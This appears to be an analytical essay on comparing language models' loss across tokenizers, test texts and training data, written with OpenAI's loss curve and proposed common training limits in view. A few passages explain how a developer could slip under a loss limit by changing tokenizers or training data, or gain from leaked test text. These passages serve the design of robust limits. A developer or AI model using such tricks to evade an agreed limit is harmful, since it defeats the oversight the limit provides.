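The leading companies' tokenizers split the same text into very different numbers of tokens. Playcode, which sells an AI website builder, ran a 2,888-character file of TypeScript code through several of them for its blog post *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* (2026).

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Characters per token |
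|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.x | 681 | 4.24 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 4.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 3.66 |
| Claude, older | 898 | 3.22 |
| Claude, newest | 1,178 | 2.45 |

If a GPT model and a Claude model gave this file the same probability, they would have the same total loss, but the Claude model's would be divided among 73% more tokens, so its loss per token would be 42% lower. One file can't represent all code, and Playcode puts the ratio of token counts at about 1.4 for English prose, instead of 1.73. But either ratio changes loss per token by far more than the improvement from one model generation to the next.

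On the day Pachocki's post was published, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that if developers agreed on a limit in loss per token, Claude models would appear much closer to it than equally good GPT models. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy.

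### Deriving bits per byte

Treating "all night" as one token raised the average loss per token on "Rain fell all night". The total loss stayed the same because the probability of the longer token is the product of the probabilities of the two separate tokens, 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05.

This holds for a text of any length. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens, each given the ones before it, gives the probability of the whole text. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the loss L is that sum divided by the number of tokens T, so

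−ln p(text) = L × T

The left side depends only on the text and the probability the model gave it, so an evaluator can undo the division by T and divide instead by something every developer counts in the same way, usually bytes. A byte is the basic unit of computer storage. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three.

If the text has B bytes, its loss per byte is L × T / B. Since B / T is the average number of bytes per token, this equals L divided by bytes per token. The result is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce, and one bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.693. So

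bits per byte = L / (bytes per token × ln 2)

"Rain fell all night" has 19 bytes, including the spaces. Suppose one model splits it into four tokens, averaging 4.75 bytes, and has a loss of 2.13 nats per token. Another splits it into three tokens, averaging 6.33 bytes, and has a loss of 2.84 nats per token. Dividing each loss by the average bytes per token and converting nats to bits gives 0.647 bits per byte for both models.

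The conversion can also reverse a ranking. Take two invented models and a test text of one million bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, nats per token | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 208,333 |
| Total, nats | 500,000 | 479,167 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.691 |
| Compressed size, bytes | 90,200 | 86,400 |

Model A has the lower loss per token, but model B predicts the text better and could compress it into a smaller file. B's tokens are 20% longer, so the two models would tie if B's loss per token were 2.4.

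Sabrina Mielke explained in a 2019 blog post, *Can you compare perplexity across different segmentations?*, that models with different tokenizers can be compared once their total log-probabilities are divided by the same count. Gao and colleagues introduced a large public collection of training text in *The Pile* (2020), where they used bits per byte rather than bits per character because it isn't always clear what counts as one character. On their collection, the GPT-2 tokenizer averaged about 3.4 bytes per token.

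An evaluator has to measure bytes per token on the test text itself. Using Playcode's ratio for prose, 1.4, to convert losses on TypeScript would give a result that is off by more than 20%. OpenAI's tokenizers are public but its test code is private, so outsiders have to guess the ratio for OpenAI's chart. OpenAI could publish this one number for each tokenizer and disclose almost nothing about the code.

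### OpenAI's change of tokenizer

OpenAI has the same problem within its own curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. According to VentureBeat, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all use its successor, o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large and so has room for longer tokens.

It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the tokenizer. Mowshowitz still listed this as a concern eight days after the chart appeared. Raschka explains the charted figure as an ordinary average over tokens, which would mean no correction, but that explanation describes the standard method and doesn't come from OpenAI. The replies from OpenAI's employees were about a future common limit. The question can't be answered from the losses either, because a small improvement with a correction and a larger one without it could both have produced GPT-4o's 0.904.

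Token counts can be used to estimate the size of the possible error. Lecture slides from SDSU (San Diego State University) count the tokens in "The Verdict", a short story of 20,479 characters, as 4,943 in cl100k and 4,836 in o200k. The newer tokens are therefore about 2.2% longer on average. GPT-4o's loss is less than 1% below GPT-4's. If the 2.2% difference also held for OpenAI's code and the chart did not correct for the change of tokenizer, GPT-4o's loss in cl100k tokens would be about 0.885, and the real improvement over GPT-4 would be nearly 3%. The difference in token length could be larger or smaller for code than for a short story.

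Correcting for tokens that are 2.2% longer would add about 0.02 to the drop between GPT-3.5 and the models of early 2026, or roughly 0.007 a year. The earlier rate of decline would then be about 0.029 a year instead of 0.022, and the acceleration in 2026 would be between five and six times instead of seven. That is still well inside METR's range, which 机器之心 gives as about 4 to 10 times. The doubt about cl100k therefore matters a good deal when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o, but has little effect on the overall shape of the curve.

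A tokenizer change is less likely to explain the start of the later decline, which began with GPT-5.3, because Playcode was still using o200k for GPT-5.x in July 2026. It is less clear whether the GPT-6 models kept the same tokenizer. For a new tokenizer to account for the whole drop from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to Astra's 0.761, its tokens would have to be about 13% shorter. A company would be unlikely to make such a change by accident, but it might choose shorter tokens for other reasons. For example, Claude's newest tokenizer produces 31% more tokens from Playcode's file than the older one did.

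### The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic

A difference in units could account for most of the gap between the two companies' losses. If Astra's 0.761 is in nats per token and OpenAI's tokens average 4 bytes on its test code, the formula gives Astra a loss of 0.761 / (4 × 0.693), or about 0.27 bits per byte. If Fable 5.2's 0.237 is already in bits per byte, more than 90% of the gap would disappear.

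This is only an illustration, because neither the units nor the texts are known to match. Different assumptions about Anthropic's unit lead to very different conclusions:

| Assumed unit of Fable 5.2's 0.237 | In bits per byte | Compared with Astra at 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Nats per token, 2.45 bytes per token | 0.14 | About half |
| Bits per byte | 0.237 | 14% lower |
| Nats per byte | 0.34 | 25% higher |

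The first of these would mean that Fable 5.2 compresses code about twice as well as Astra, or that Anthropic's test code is far more predictable than OpenAI's. The last would put Astra ahead. Even a reader who knew that both companies had tested on the same files could not tell which model was better without knowing the unit.

Anthropic probably reports loss per byte or corrects for the tokenizer in some other way. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the older tokenizer and Fable 5.2 uses the newest, and if Playcode's file is typical, the change of tokenizer alone should have cut the loss per token by about 24%. But Anthropic's reported loss fell by only 15% between those two models. If that were raw loss per token, Claude would have become worse at predicting code over a year and a half, which is very hard to believe. This inference rests on one file, and a statement of the unit from Anthropic would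 be much better evidence.

A common unit such as bits per byte would also prevent developers from evading a limit on loss by changing tokenizers. Suppose developers agreed not to go below 0.70 nats per token, and one of them expected its next model to reach 0.68. If it switched to a tokenizer with tokens 5% longer, a model that predicted text equally well would have a loss of 0.714, which is above the limit. Its loss in bits per byte would not change.

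### One text, many tokenizations

The derivation treats the probability of the tokens as the probability of the text. This is slightly wrong, because a model can usually produce the same text from different tokens. It could write "night" as one token, as "ni" followed by "ght", or letter by letter. A five-letter word can be split in four places, so there are up to 16 ways to divide it, and that maximum doubles with each additional letter.

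A text can be split into tokens in more than one way. The tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, and the standard loss counts only the probability of that split. The model's probability for the text is the sum over all possible splits. Loss in bits per byte is therefore always a little too high, and the error may be larger for one model than for another.

Cao and Rimell (2021) argued in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* that evaluators should sum the probabilities of all tokenizations of a text. Computing this sum exactly is infeasible for long texts, so they estimated it from samples. In their tests on English and German models, including the alternative tokenizations sometimes improved perplexity significantly, especially on text unlike the training data. They linked the size of the improvement to how uncertain the tokenizer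 was about where to split the text.

In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated how much including alternative tokenizations changes the log-probability a model assigns to a text. They tested a range of models that were then state of the art, using importance sampling, which draws alternative tokenizations from a simpler distribution and weights each one to correct for how often that distribution produces it. The change was no more than 0.5% in most cases, but it was larger for text with long, complex words.

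For Astra, 0.5% would be about 0.004 nats per token, roughly an eighth of the difference between Astra and OpenAI's unreleased November model. The error in a comparison should usually be smaller, because both models' losses are too high and part of the excess cancels. The effect may be larger for code than for ordinary prose, because variable names often run several words together and so resemble the long words for which Chirkova and colleagues found a larger effect. Neither study tested the current models, so someone would have to repeat the measurement on them.

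*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models* (Phan et al., 2024) shows how to turn a model that predicts tokens into one that predicts bytes, without retraining it. The method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could cover the next byte, assuming that the model follows the tokenizer's usual way of splitting text. It helps most when a text breaks off in the middle of a token. On tasks where the model had to fill a gap in a program, it improved results by 18%. Breaks in the middle of a token are rare in a long test file, so the effect on the average loss should be much smaller.

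### Context, line endings and end markers

Differences in context can produce a larger error than alternative tokenizations. Developers measure a model's context window, the maximum amount of earlier text it can use, in tokens, so the same number of tokens covers less text when tokens are shorter. VentureBeat noted that Claude's tokens are shorter than OpenAI's, so the advantage of Claude's advertised 200,000-token window over OpenAI's 128,000-token window is smaller in actual text than in tokens.

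The same thing happens if an evaluator tests loss by giving every model 8,192 tokens of earlier text. At the token lengths Playcode measured, a GPT model would receive about 34,700 characters of TypeScript before each prediction, and a Claude model about 20,100. If a function were defined 30,000 characters back, only the GPT model would have the definition in its context. Correctly converting both losses to bits per byte would not remove the GPT model's advantage.

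How the evaluator divides a long text also affects the result. The simplest way is to cut it into separate blocks, but then the first tokens in each block have almost no context. The evaluator can instead overlap the blocks and score only the later part of each. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reports in its documentation that a large version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 19.44 on a set of Wikipedia articles with separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. When each block overlapped half of the one before, the perplexity fell to about 16.4.

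That is a drop of about 0.17 nats per token, or almost 6%, for the same model on the same text. The November model's loss is only about 4% below Astra's. Modern context windows are far longer than GPT-2's, so a smaller share of tokens falls near the start of a block and the effect should be smaller. Even so, if two companies followed different procedures, the procedures could easily create a difference as large as the one the companies were trying to measure.

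An evaluator can prevent most of this by fixing the context in bytes, so that each model gets, say, the previous 30,000 bytes, however many tokens that takes. The length is still a judgment. A short context does not measure how well a model can use a long one, and a very long context may exceed the lengths used to pretrain some base models, so testing several lengths would be more informative than testing one.

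The byte count can also differ. Some tokenizers normalise text before splitting it, for example by merging different encodings of the same accented letter or replacing one kind of line ending with another. The model then predicts a simpler text than the original. Windows files end each line with two bytes, while most other systems use one. If the lines of a program average 35 bytes with a single-byte ending, the extra byte makes the file almost 3% longer. If the model predicted the shortened text but someone divided its total loss by the original length, the reported loss per byte would be almost 3% too low. Using a tokenizer that preserves every byte, or normalising the file once before giving it to any model, avoids this error.

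Developers also add special tokens that are not part of the text, such as markers for the start and end of a document. A model that always saw a start marker in training may predict badly if the evaluator leaves it out. The evaluator also has to decide whether to score the end marker. On Playcode's file of 681 tokens, a model with Astra's average loss would have a total loss of about 518 nats. If it gave the end marker a probability of 1%, that marker would add 4.6 nats, or about 0.9%. On a file ten times as long, it would add less than 0.1%, so the choice matters mainly for test sets of short files.

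### Vocabulary size as a design choice

O'Shei objects that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens will have a very different loss from one with a smaller vocabulary, even if the models have the same capacity. Bits per byte removes the part of this difference that comes from measuring loss per token. It still reflects the tokenizer's effect on what the model learns, as it should, because any improvement in prediction from a well-chosen tokenizer is real.

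Longer tokens let a developer fit more text into the same number of training tokens. At the token lengths in Playcode's file, a trillion tokens would hold 73% more TypeScript with OpenAI's tokenizer than with Claude's newest. But every entry in the vocabulary needs its own parameters, and the rarer entries appear too seldom in training for the model to learn them well. With shorter tokens, the model does more computation for each byte of text, which may improve its predictions. Bits per byte would reflect any improvement but not the extra computation.

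Tao and colleagues studied the trade-off in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024), using models with between 33 million and 3 billion parameters. To compare loss across vocabularies, they corrected it for vocabulary size before fitting their formulas. They found that larger models need larger vocabularies, and estimated that Meta's Llama 2 70B should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. When they enlarged the vocabulary of a 3-billion-parameter model from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens without changing the training compute, its score on a set of school science questions rose from 29.1 to 32.0.

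*Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) separated the tokens a model reads from the tokens it predicts, and enlarged the input vocabulary. In its experiments, training loss fell by about the same amount each time the input vocabulary was multiplied by a given factor. With a very large input vocabulary, a model could match one twice its size without additional compute. A conversion of units could not explain that improvement, because enlarging the input vocabulary leaves the unit of loss unchanged.

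The tokenizer may also affect what a given loss implies about performance elsewhere. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between a model's loss on one body of text and its loss on other texts and on tasks depended on the training data and the tokenizer, while model size and training settings had little influence. Part of the tokenizer's influence could come from the units, because a tokenizer that makes long tokens on one text may make short ones on another. If some of the influence remains after conversion to bits per byte, we could still expect two models with equal scores on one text to differ on another.

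### How much the conversion settles

Converting the units solves most of the problem of comparing losses across tokenizers. Both Huang and colleagues and Ivanov found close fits across many tokenizers, which would be unlikely if large distortions remained after the conversion.

Setting a limit requires more precision than showing a broad correlation. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as log-perplexity enters a range of about 0.68 to 0.70. At 4 bytes per token, that is 0.245 to 0.252 bits per byte, a difference of only 3%. Alternative tokenizations would probably not change a model's loss by that much, but a difference in context could. Developers would have to agree on the context, the byte count and the treatment of markers before they agreed on a limit.

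Even in bits per byte, the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published would still come from different code.

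## Whether the text used for testing changes the ranking

Even within code, some programming languages are much easier to predict than others. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* scores 95 open-weight base models on 14 kinds of recently published text. The model with the best average, Google's Gemma 4 31B, has a loss of 0.379 bits per byte on Python code and 0.247 on C++, which is 35% lower. OpenAI's loss on its own code fell by 26% between GPT-3.5 and the unreleased model of November 2026. If one company's test files were mostly Python and another's mostly C++, the difference in language could affect their losses more than four years of progress.

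### Why loss differs between kinds of text

Code is easier to predict than fiction. It is repetitive, and the indentation of one line usually determines that of the next, whereas a novelist can choose the next word much more freely. Mathematics papers fall in between because they combine ordinary prose with notation that recurs throughout the paper.

The table gives losses in bits per byte for three models on the leaderboard. Uncheatable Eval reports the compressed size of each text as a percentage of its original size. A byte has eight bits, so each percentage point equals 0.08 bits per byte.

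| Test text | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 35B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ code | 0.247 | 0.261 | 0.334 |
| Python code | 0.379 | 0.393 | 0.503 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.505 | 0.488 | 0.598 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.554 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| BBC News | 0.602 | 0.669 | 0.644 |
| Fan fiction | 0.730 | 0.773 | 0.779 |

Most test sets mix several kinds of text. The loss on the whole set is a weighted average of the losses on its parts:

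L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of the first kind of text and L₁ is the model's loss on it. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token on web text and 1.0 on code. If 10% of the test tokens are code, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.9. If 40% are code, the average is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.6, which is 16% lower for the same model.

During training, developers usually track loss on held-out text from their own data mixture, which has the same shares of code and prose as the training data. A developer that trains on more code is therefore testing on text that is easier to predict, so its loss can't be compared directly with another developer's.

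*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, treats this as obvious. The experimenters combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public training data from the same years. They used held-out loss to choose the best model size for each combination, but compared models with different training data by their benchmark scores.

### Close competitors change places

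Giving every model the same test removes the problem of unequal mixtures, but the mixture of text in that test can still decide which model wins. A model that does better on every kind of text will win however the kinds are weighted, but few models do. Even Gemma 4 31B leads in only nine of the 14 columns, and other models beat it on scientific papers.

Gemma 3 27B and JoyAI-LLM-Flash are both in the leaderboard's top ten, and which one ranks higher depends on the mix of text in the test. Gemma has a loss of 0.414 bits per byte on Python and 0.616 on BBC News, while JoyAI has 0.383 and 0.672. On a test with equal amounts of each, Gemma has the lower loss, 0.515 against 0.528. On a test that is 80% Python, JoyAI has the lower loss, 0.441 against 0.454. The two models tie when Python makes up about 65% of the text.

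Among the ten models with the best averages, the order on Python is almost unrelated to the order on BBC News. JoyAI comes second on Python and last on news, and Gemma 3 27B comes ninth on Python and second on news. The rank correlation is 0.01, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical.

Picking the top ten by average exaggerates how much the ranking changes with the text, because a model that is weak on one text has to be strong on another to make the top ten. Across the full leaderboard, which runs from 135 million to 49 billion parameters, larger models generally do better on every text. But a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is more like a comparison within the top ten.

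Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023, is an extreme case. It ranks 41st by average, yet it has a lower loss on BBC News than Qwen3.5 35B, a much newer model from Alibaba that ranks second. On Python, Qwen's loss is 22% lower than Llama's. Qwen uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, which may partly explain its weakness on news but doesn't explain its advantage on code.

The ranking of larger models also changes with the test text. Magic, a company that builds coding models, tested four open-weight base models and its own latest model on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives the losses in bits per byte.

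| Base model | Private code | Research papers | Worked mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |
| Magic V5 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra are nearly tied on code and papers, but Nemotron's loss on worked mathematics is 9% lower. Kimi K2 beats DeepSeek V4 Flash on code and mathematics but loses to it on papers. Magic's model ranks first on every test, but this result deserves more caution than the others because Magic chose the tests and included its own codebase in the private code.

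The choice of test text changes the size of a lead even more than the order of the models. Magic fitted scaling laws to estimate how much more compute DeepSeek V4 Pro used than Magic's recipe would need to reach the same loss. It estimated 21 times as much on mathematics papers, 48 times on private code, 120 times on computer science papers and 127 times on worked mathematics.

### The advantage of familiar text

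A model predicts text better when it has trained on similar text. Rasmus Larsen (2025), in *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression*, used base models to compress Danish, English and Python text, where better prediction produces smaller files. Among six models in the published summary, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B did best on Python and worst on Danish news, Wikipedia and non-fiction. Compared with Qwen's, the compressed files from EuroLLM 9B, a European model, were 54% larger for Python but 12% smaller for Danish news.

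Neither result settles which model is better, because a Danish newspaper and a software company would reasonably choose different ones. But if AI developers had to agree on a common limit, a test with a lot of Danish would leave Qwen's developer more room before reaching it than a test with a lot of Python.

The advantage also changes as models get larger. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 small models, 85 on each of three public datasets, and compared their losses on different subjects and varieties of English. They describe the ratio between a model's losses on two texts as

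G(F) = γF^Δβ

F is training compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference in how fast the two losses fall. If Δβ is zero, the ratio is the same at every scale.

The text used for testing often doesn't change the ranking, but it can change how much models improve. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, a mixture of web pages and AI-written rephrasings of web pages, the loss on science and engineering questions fell 36%, from 2.45 to 1.56, as compute rose a hundredfold. The loss on humanities questions was expected to fall 49%, from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and engineering loss would therefore shrink from 1.29 to 1.03, which makes Δβ about −0.05.

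The training data affected these gaps. For models trained on CommonPile, which contains a lot of academic work, the humanities gap started at 29%, but at the largest scale all subjects were within 5% of science and engineering. For models trained on DCLM Baseline, a set of filtered web pages, the humanities gap started at 21% and was still 12% at the largest scale. Held and colleagues also found that models generally improved faster on regional varieties of English with more speakers online.

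These models used at most 10^20 operations, far fewer than a frontier model, so the exact gaps won't be the same for frontier models. But the choice of test text could still affect how fast a frontier developer's loss appears to fall.

Familiarity can also come from formatting. Developers use parsers to turn PDFs into training text, and each parser leaves its own pattern of line breaks and errors. A model can learn these patterns, so Magic used one parser for its training data and another for its tests.

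A company's private code poses a similar problem. OpenAI's engineers also publish code, which probably shares naming habits and internal conventions with the private files. An OpenAI model could learn those habits without seeing the test, and it would have seen more of them than a Claude model if OpenAI had also trained on internal documents. The advantage could be larger still if OpenAI's own coding models wrote some of the test files. Magic's worked mathematics has a version of this problem, because another developer's model, Kimi K3, wrote the solutions. A base model trained on a lot of similar AI-written reasoning should do well on them.

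### When the test text leaks into training

A model trained on the test text itself has a much bigger advantage. Suppose 5% of the tokens in OpenAI's test code had leaked into Astra's training data, and Astra had memorised them well enough to bring their average loss down to 0.1. If its loss on the rest stayed at 0.761, its overall loss would be 0.95 × 0.761 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.728, which is lower than the 0.732 of OpenAI's stronger unreleased model.

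Developers can search their training data for copies of test documents. Magic removed test documents that, after normalisation, shared any 96-character stretch with its training data, and others that were too similar overall. It could not check other developers' training data because it had no access to it. Any test documents in that data would make those developers' models look better than they are.

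Rewording the test documents may not fully remove the advantage of having memorised them. For its tests of factual knowledge, Magic had another company's model reword or summarise the source documents, so that a model would get less credit for memorising exact sentences. Nemotron still predicted specific numbers and phrases from some medical documents extremely well. Magic suspects that Nemotron had memorised the sources, but memorisation is hard to separate from legitimate knowledge, since a model that knows a drug's standard dose should be able to predict it.

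Another approach is to test models on text written after their training ended. Uncheatable Eval collects new papers, news articles and code projects, often only a week or two old. Rasmus Larsen used online text from 2025 and Danish e-books from a personal collection that stays private. The e-books are unlikely to be in most training data.

New text can contain old text, though. A program uploaded this week may include files copied from a ten-year-old project. Such copying could be one reason two tests on recent Python code give such different results for the same models. Qwen3 30B's loss is 13% lower than Gemma 3 27B's on Rasmus Larsen's Python files, but only 1% lower on Uncheatable Eval's. The two tests also give the models different amounts of context, so copying may not be the cause.

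Text that is new to current models may end up in the training data of later ones. An evaluator who replaces the test text has to run the old models on the new text to keep results comparable over time. For closed models, the developer has to keep the old base models and agree to run them.

### Ord's criticisms of OpenAI's curve

OpenAI kept its test files fixed, so the mixture of text did not change, but the files contain only code. Ivanov reports Toby Ord's more specific criticism that newer models are trained with more focus on code. If so, OpenAI's loss on code could have fallen faster than its loss on other text, and the curve would exaggerate the general improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, and the greater focus on code is one way that could happen.

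The open-weight leaderboard makes this criticism more plausible. The table uses Uncheatable Eval's figures to compare older and newer models of similar size from two developers.

| Change in loss | Python | JavaScript | English Wikipedia | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3.5 9B | −6.0% | −11.0% | −3.2% | +0.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | −8.5% | −7.8% | −2.2% | −2.2% |

Both developers' models improved much more on code than on prose. Testing the Qwen models only on JavaScript would show rapid progress, while testing them only on BBC News would show none. A greater focus on code is an obvious explanation. The loss on news may also have a larger irreducible part, but that can't explain why Qwen's loss on news went up.

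OpenAI's total improvement of 26% is much larger than any of these changes, and a focus on code seems unlikely to explain all of it. The sharp bend in early 2026 is harder to explain this way, because a gradual shift towards code would change the slope gradually. OpenAI would have had to increase its focus on code abruptly at about that time.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the bend. The bend coincides with a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. gw argues that once OpenAI solved this problem, it could apply the improvements it had accumulated and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to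 be more convincing than this one.

The bend could therefore be real even if a test on code makes it look steeper. OpenAI could check this by running the same 13 base models on a few hundred recent news articles, then publish the second curve. The test would take little compute compared with training any of the models.

### Ivanov's test with three mixtures

Ivanov ran the most direct test of whether the choice of text matters, starting with all 20 reasoning models that had both an ECI score and an available base model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was too large for the machine. The other 19 came out between January 2025 and July 2026.

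Ivanov measured each base model's loss on three mixtures, one of web text, one of code and one of miscellaneous text. Each mixture combined three datasets, and all the text was newer than the knowledge cutoff of every model. The formula that relates these losses to the finished models' scores has the form

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant b measures how much ECI changes with loss among models released at the same time, and c measures how much ECI rises per year among models with the same loss.

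The fit gives c as 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Using Epoch AI's method, Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight models had improved by 13.3 points a year since reasoning models appeared. c is 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same share held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could slow progress by at most about half, because the other half would continue without any further drop in loss.

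The choice of mixture made little difference to this result. The models' losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly. Losses on individual datasets also correlated, but not always as strongly. Averaging several datasets probably helps because it reduces the effect of one model's unusual strength on a particular source. Ivanov concludes that Ord's concern about code doesn't matter much.

This is good evidence that a mixture of code can be used instead of a mixture of web text for relating loss to ability across many models. If newer models had improved on code in a way unrelated to their general ability, the code mixture should have given a noticeably different value for c. Simple changes to the method barely changed the result, and the 52% stayed within the margin of error under more drastic ones, such as using models from only one developer.

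It is weaker evidence about how two models of similar ability would rank, because Ivanov's models, like those of Huang and colleagues, differ widely in ability. The sample is also only 19 models, so the interval is wide, from 35% to 75%, and is consistent with a moderate effect of the test text.

We also can't tell from the study how OpenAI's curve would look on prose. If loss on code falls twice as fast as loss on web text, a fitted line can account for the difference with a smaller b and the same c. Ivanov's result would then hold even though the curve for code loss was twice as steep. OpenAI may also have shifted towards code more than the open-weight developers did.

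Ivanov is unsure whether the 52% applies to closed models, particularly once a limit on loss gives developers a reason to put all their effort into post-training. The study also doesn't cover developers who deliberately raise their measured loss.

### Choosing a text that predicts ability

Good prediction on one text doesn't guarantee good performance on a particular benchmark. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the training recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, beat GPT-2's recipe on held-out educational web pages, but at the largest compute budget it did worse on a set of ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Both recipes used the same tokenizer, so the units of loss can't explain the disagreement. The experimenters consider it possible that the disagreement is just noise in the benchmark scores.

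Magic's results show a bigger disagreement. Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model predicts worked mathematics solutions better than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, yet the finished Nemotron model solves 27% of Magic's private competition problems, while the finished DeepSeek model solves 65%. Magic suspects that Nemotron had weaker post-training. It may also be that a model's ability to predict Kimi K3's solutions is a poor guide to its ability to find its own. If so, better predictions of worked solutions would be weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the subject matter suggests.

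Any common test therefore requires deciding which abilities matter, and an average can hide that decision. Rasmus Larsen warns readers not to rely on the leaderboard's average column, which weights every dataset equally for no particular reason. For a limit meant to slow AI research, code and technical papers seem more relevant than fan fiction. But if only code counted, a developer close to the limit could train its model on less code and improve its other abilities. Publishing the loss on each kind of text separately would reveal such a shift, and would show whether one model's lead over another depends on how the kinds of text are weighted.

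## Whether training data changes what a given loss is worth

Two base models can have the same loss on the same unseen text, in the same unit, and still differ in ability because their developers trained them on different data. For example, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained three models of the same design and size (about 420 million parameters), each on about 8 billion tokens from a different public dataset. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages filtered for educational value, C4 is a more general web collection, and The Pile adds sources such as research papers and code.

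The table gives each model's loss on general text and on test questions. For the questions, the loss is computed only on the correct answer, with the question as context.

| Training data | FineWeb-Edu text | Average of five general texts | HellaSwag answers | MMLU answers | Average of five question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
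| C4 | 3.31 | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |

The models trained on the Pile and C4 have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, but the C4 model is better at predicting HellaSwag answers and the Pile model is better at predicting MMLU answers. Ranking by average loss on general text would put the model trained on FineWeb-Edu last, even though it is by far the best at predicting the answers to these questions.

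Much of its lead comes from MMLU, where such a small model may benefit mainly from having seen more exam-like text. Without MMLU, it keeps a smaller lead, with an average of 4.32 against about 4.7 for C4 and 4.8 for The Pile.

### Loss-to-loss prediction

These differences follow a pattern. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, 528 in total, with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters. One dataset was entirely code, one was mostly mathematics and science, and the others were web pages or broader mixtures. They also tested the models on 11 multiple-choice tasks. They found that the losses of models trained on two datasets are related by

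L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the loss of a model trained and tested on the first dataset. L₁ is the loss of a model with the same number of parameters and training tokens, trained and tested on the second. E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses on the two datasets, and K and κ are fitted constants. Subtracting E₀ from L₀ leaves the part of the loss that more scale could remove. The formula rescales that part and adds E₁, which is why it is called a shifted power law.

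The exponent κ was fairly close to 1, between 0.88 and 1.13, but K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. If K is 0.55 and κ is 1, an increase in scale that lowers the loss on the first dataset by 0.10 lowers it by only 0.055 on the second. Some of that difference comes from the test text, since each model is tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

To compare developers, we need a version that follows one model across two tests. It relates the model's loss on a common text to its loss on a task:

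L_task ≈ K(L_common − E_common)^κ + E_task

All four constants now depend on what the developer trained the model on. E_common is the loss on the common text that a model of unlimited size would reach with unlimited amounts of that developer's data. It can be well above the loss the same model would reach if trained on text like the test text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found such gaps even between two similar broad mixtures. As models trained on web pages with little code kept improving on web pages, they improved less and less on code.

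Suppose developers A and B both have a loss of 2.50 on the common text, with K = 1.2 and κ = 1 for both. A's data gives floors of 1.80 on the common text and 1.60 on the task, so its task loss is 1.2 × 0.70 + 1.60 = 2.44. B's floors are 2.10 and 2.20, so its task loss is 1.2 × 0.40 + 2.20 = 2.68. B would have to reach 2.30 on the common text to match A on the task. Limiting both developers to a loss of 2.50 on the common text would therefore stop B at a model that is weaker on the task than A's.

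The numbers above are invented, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the error from ignoring the training data. They assumed that a large model trained on another dataset would have the same task loss as an equally large model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The average error was 9.2% on HellaSwag and 24.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The models were trained with equal compute, and their losses on a common text would differ too, so the error between models with equal loss could be smaller.

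### Data, tokenizer, architecture and size

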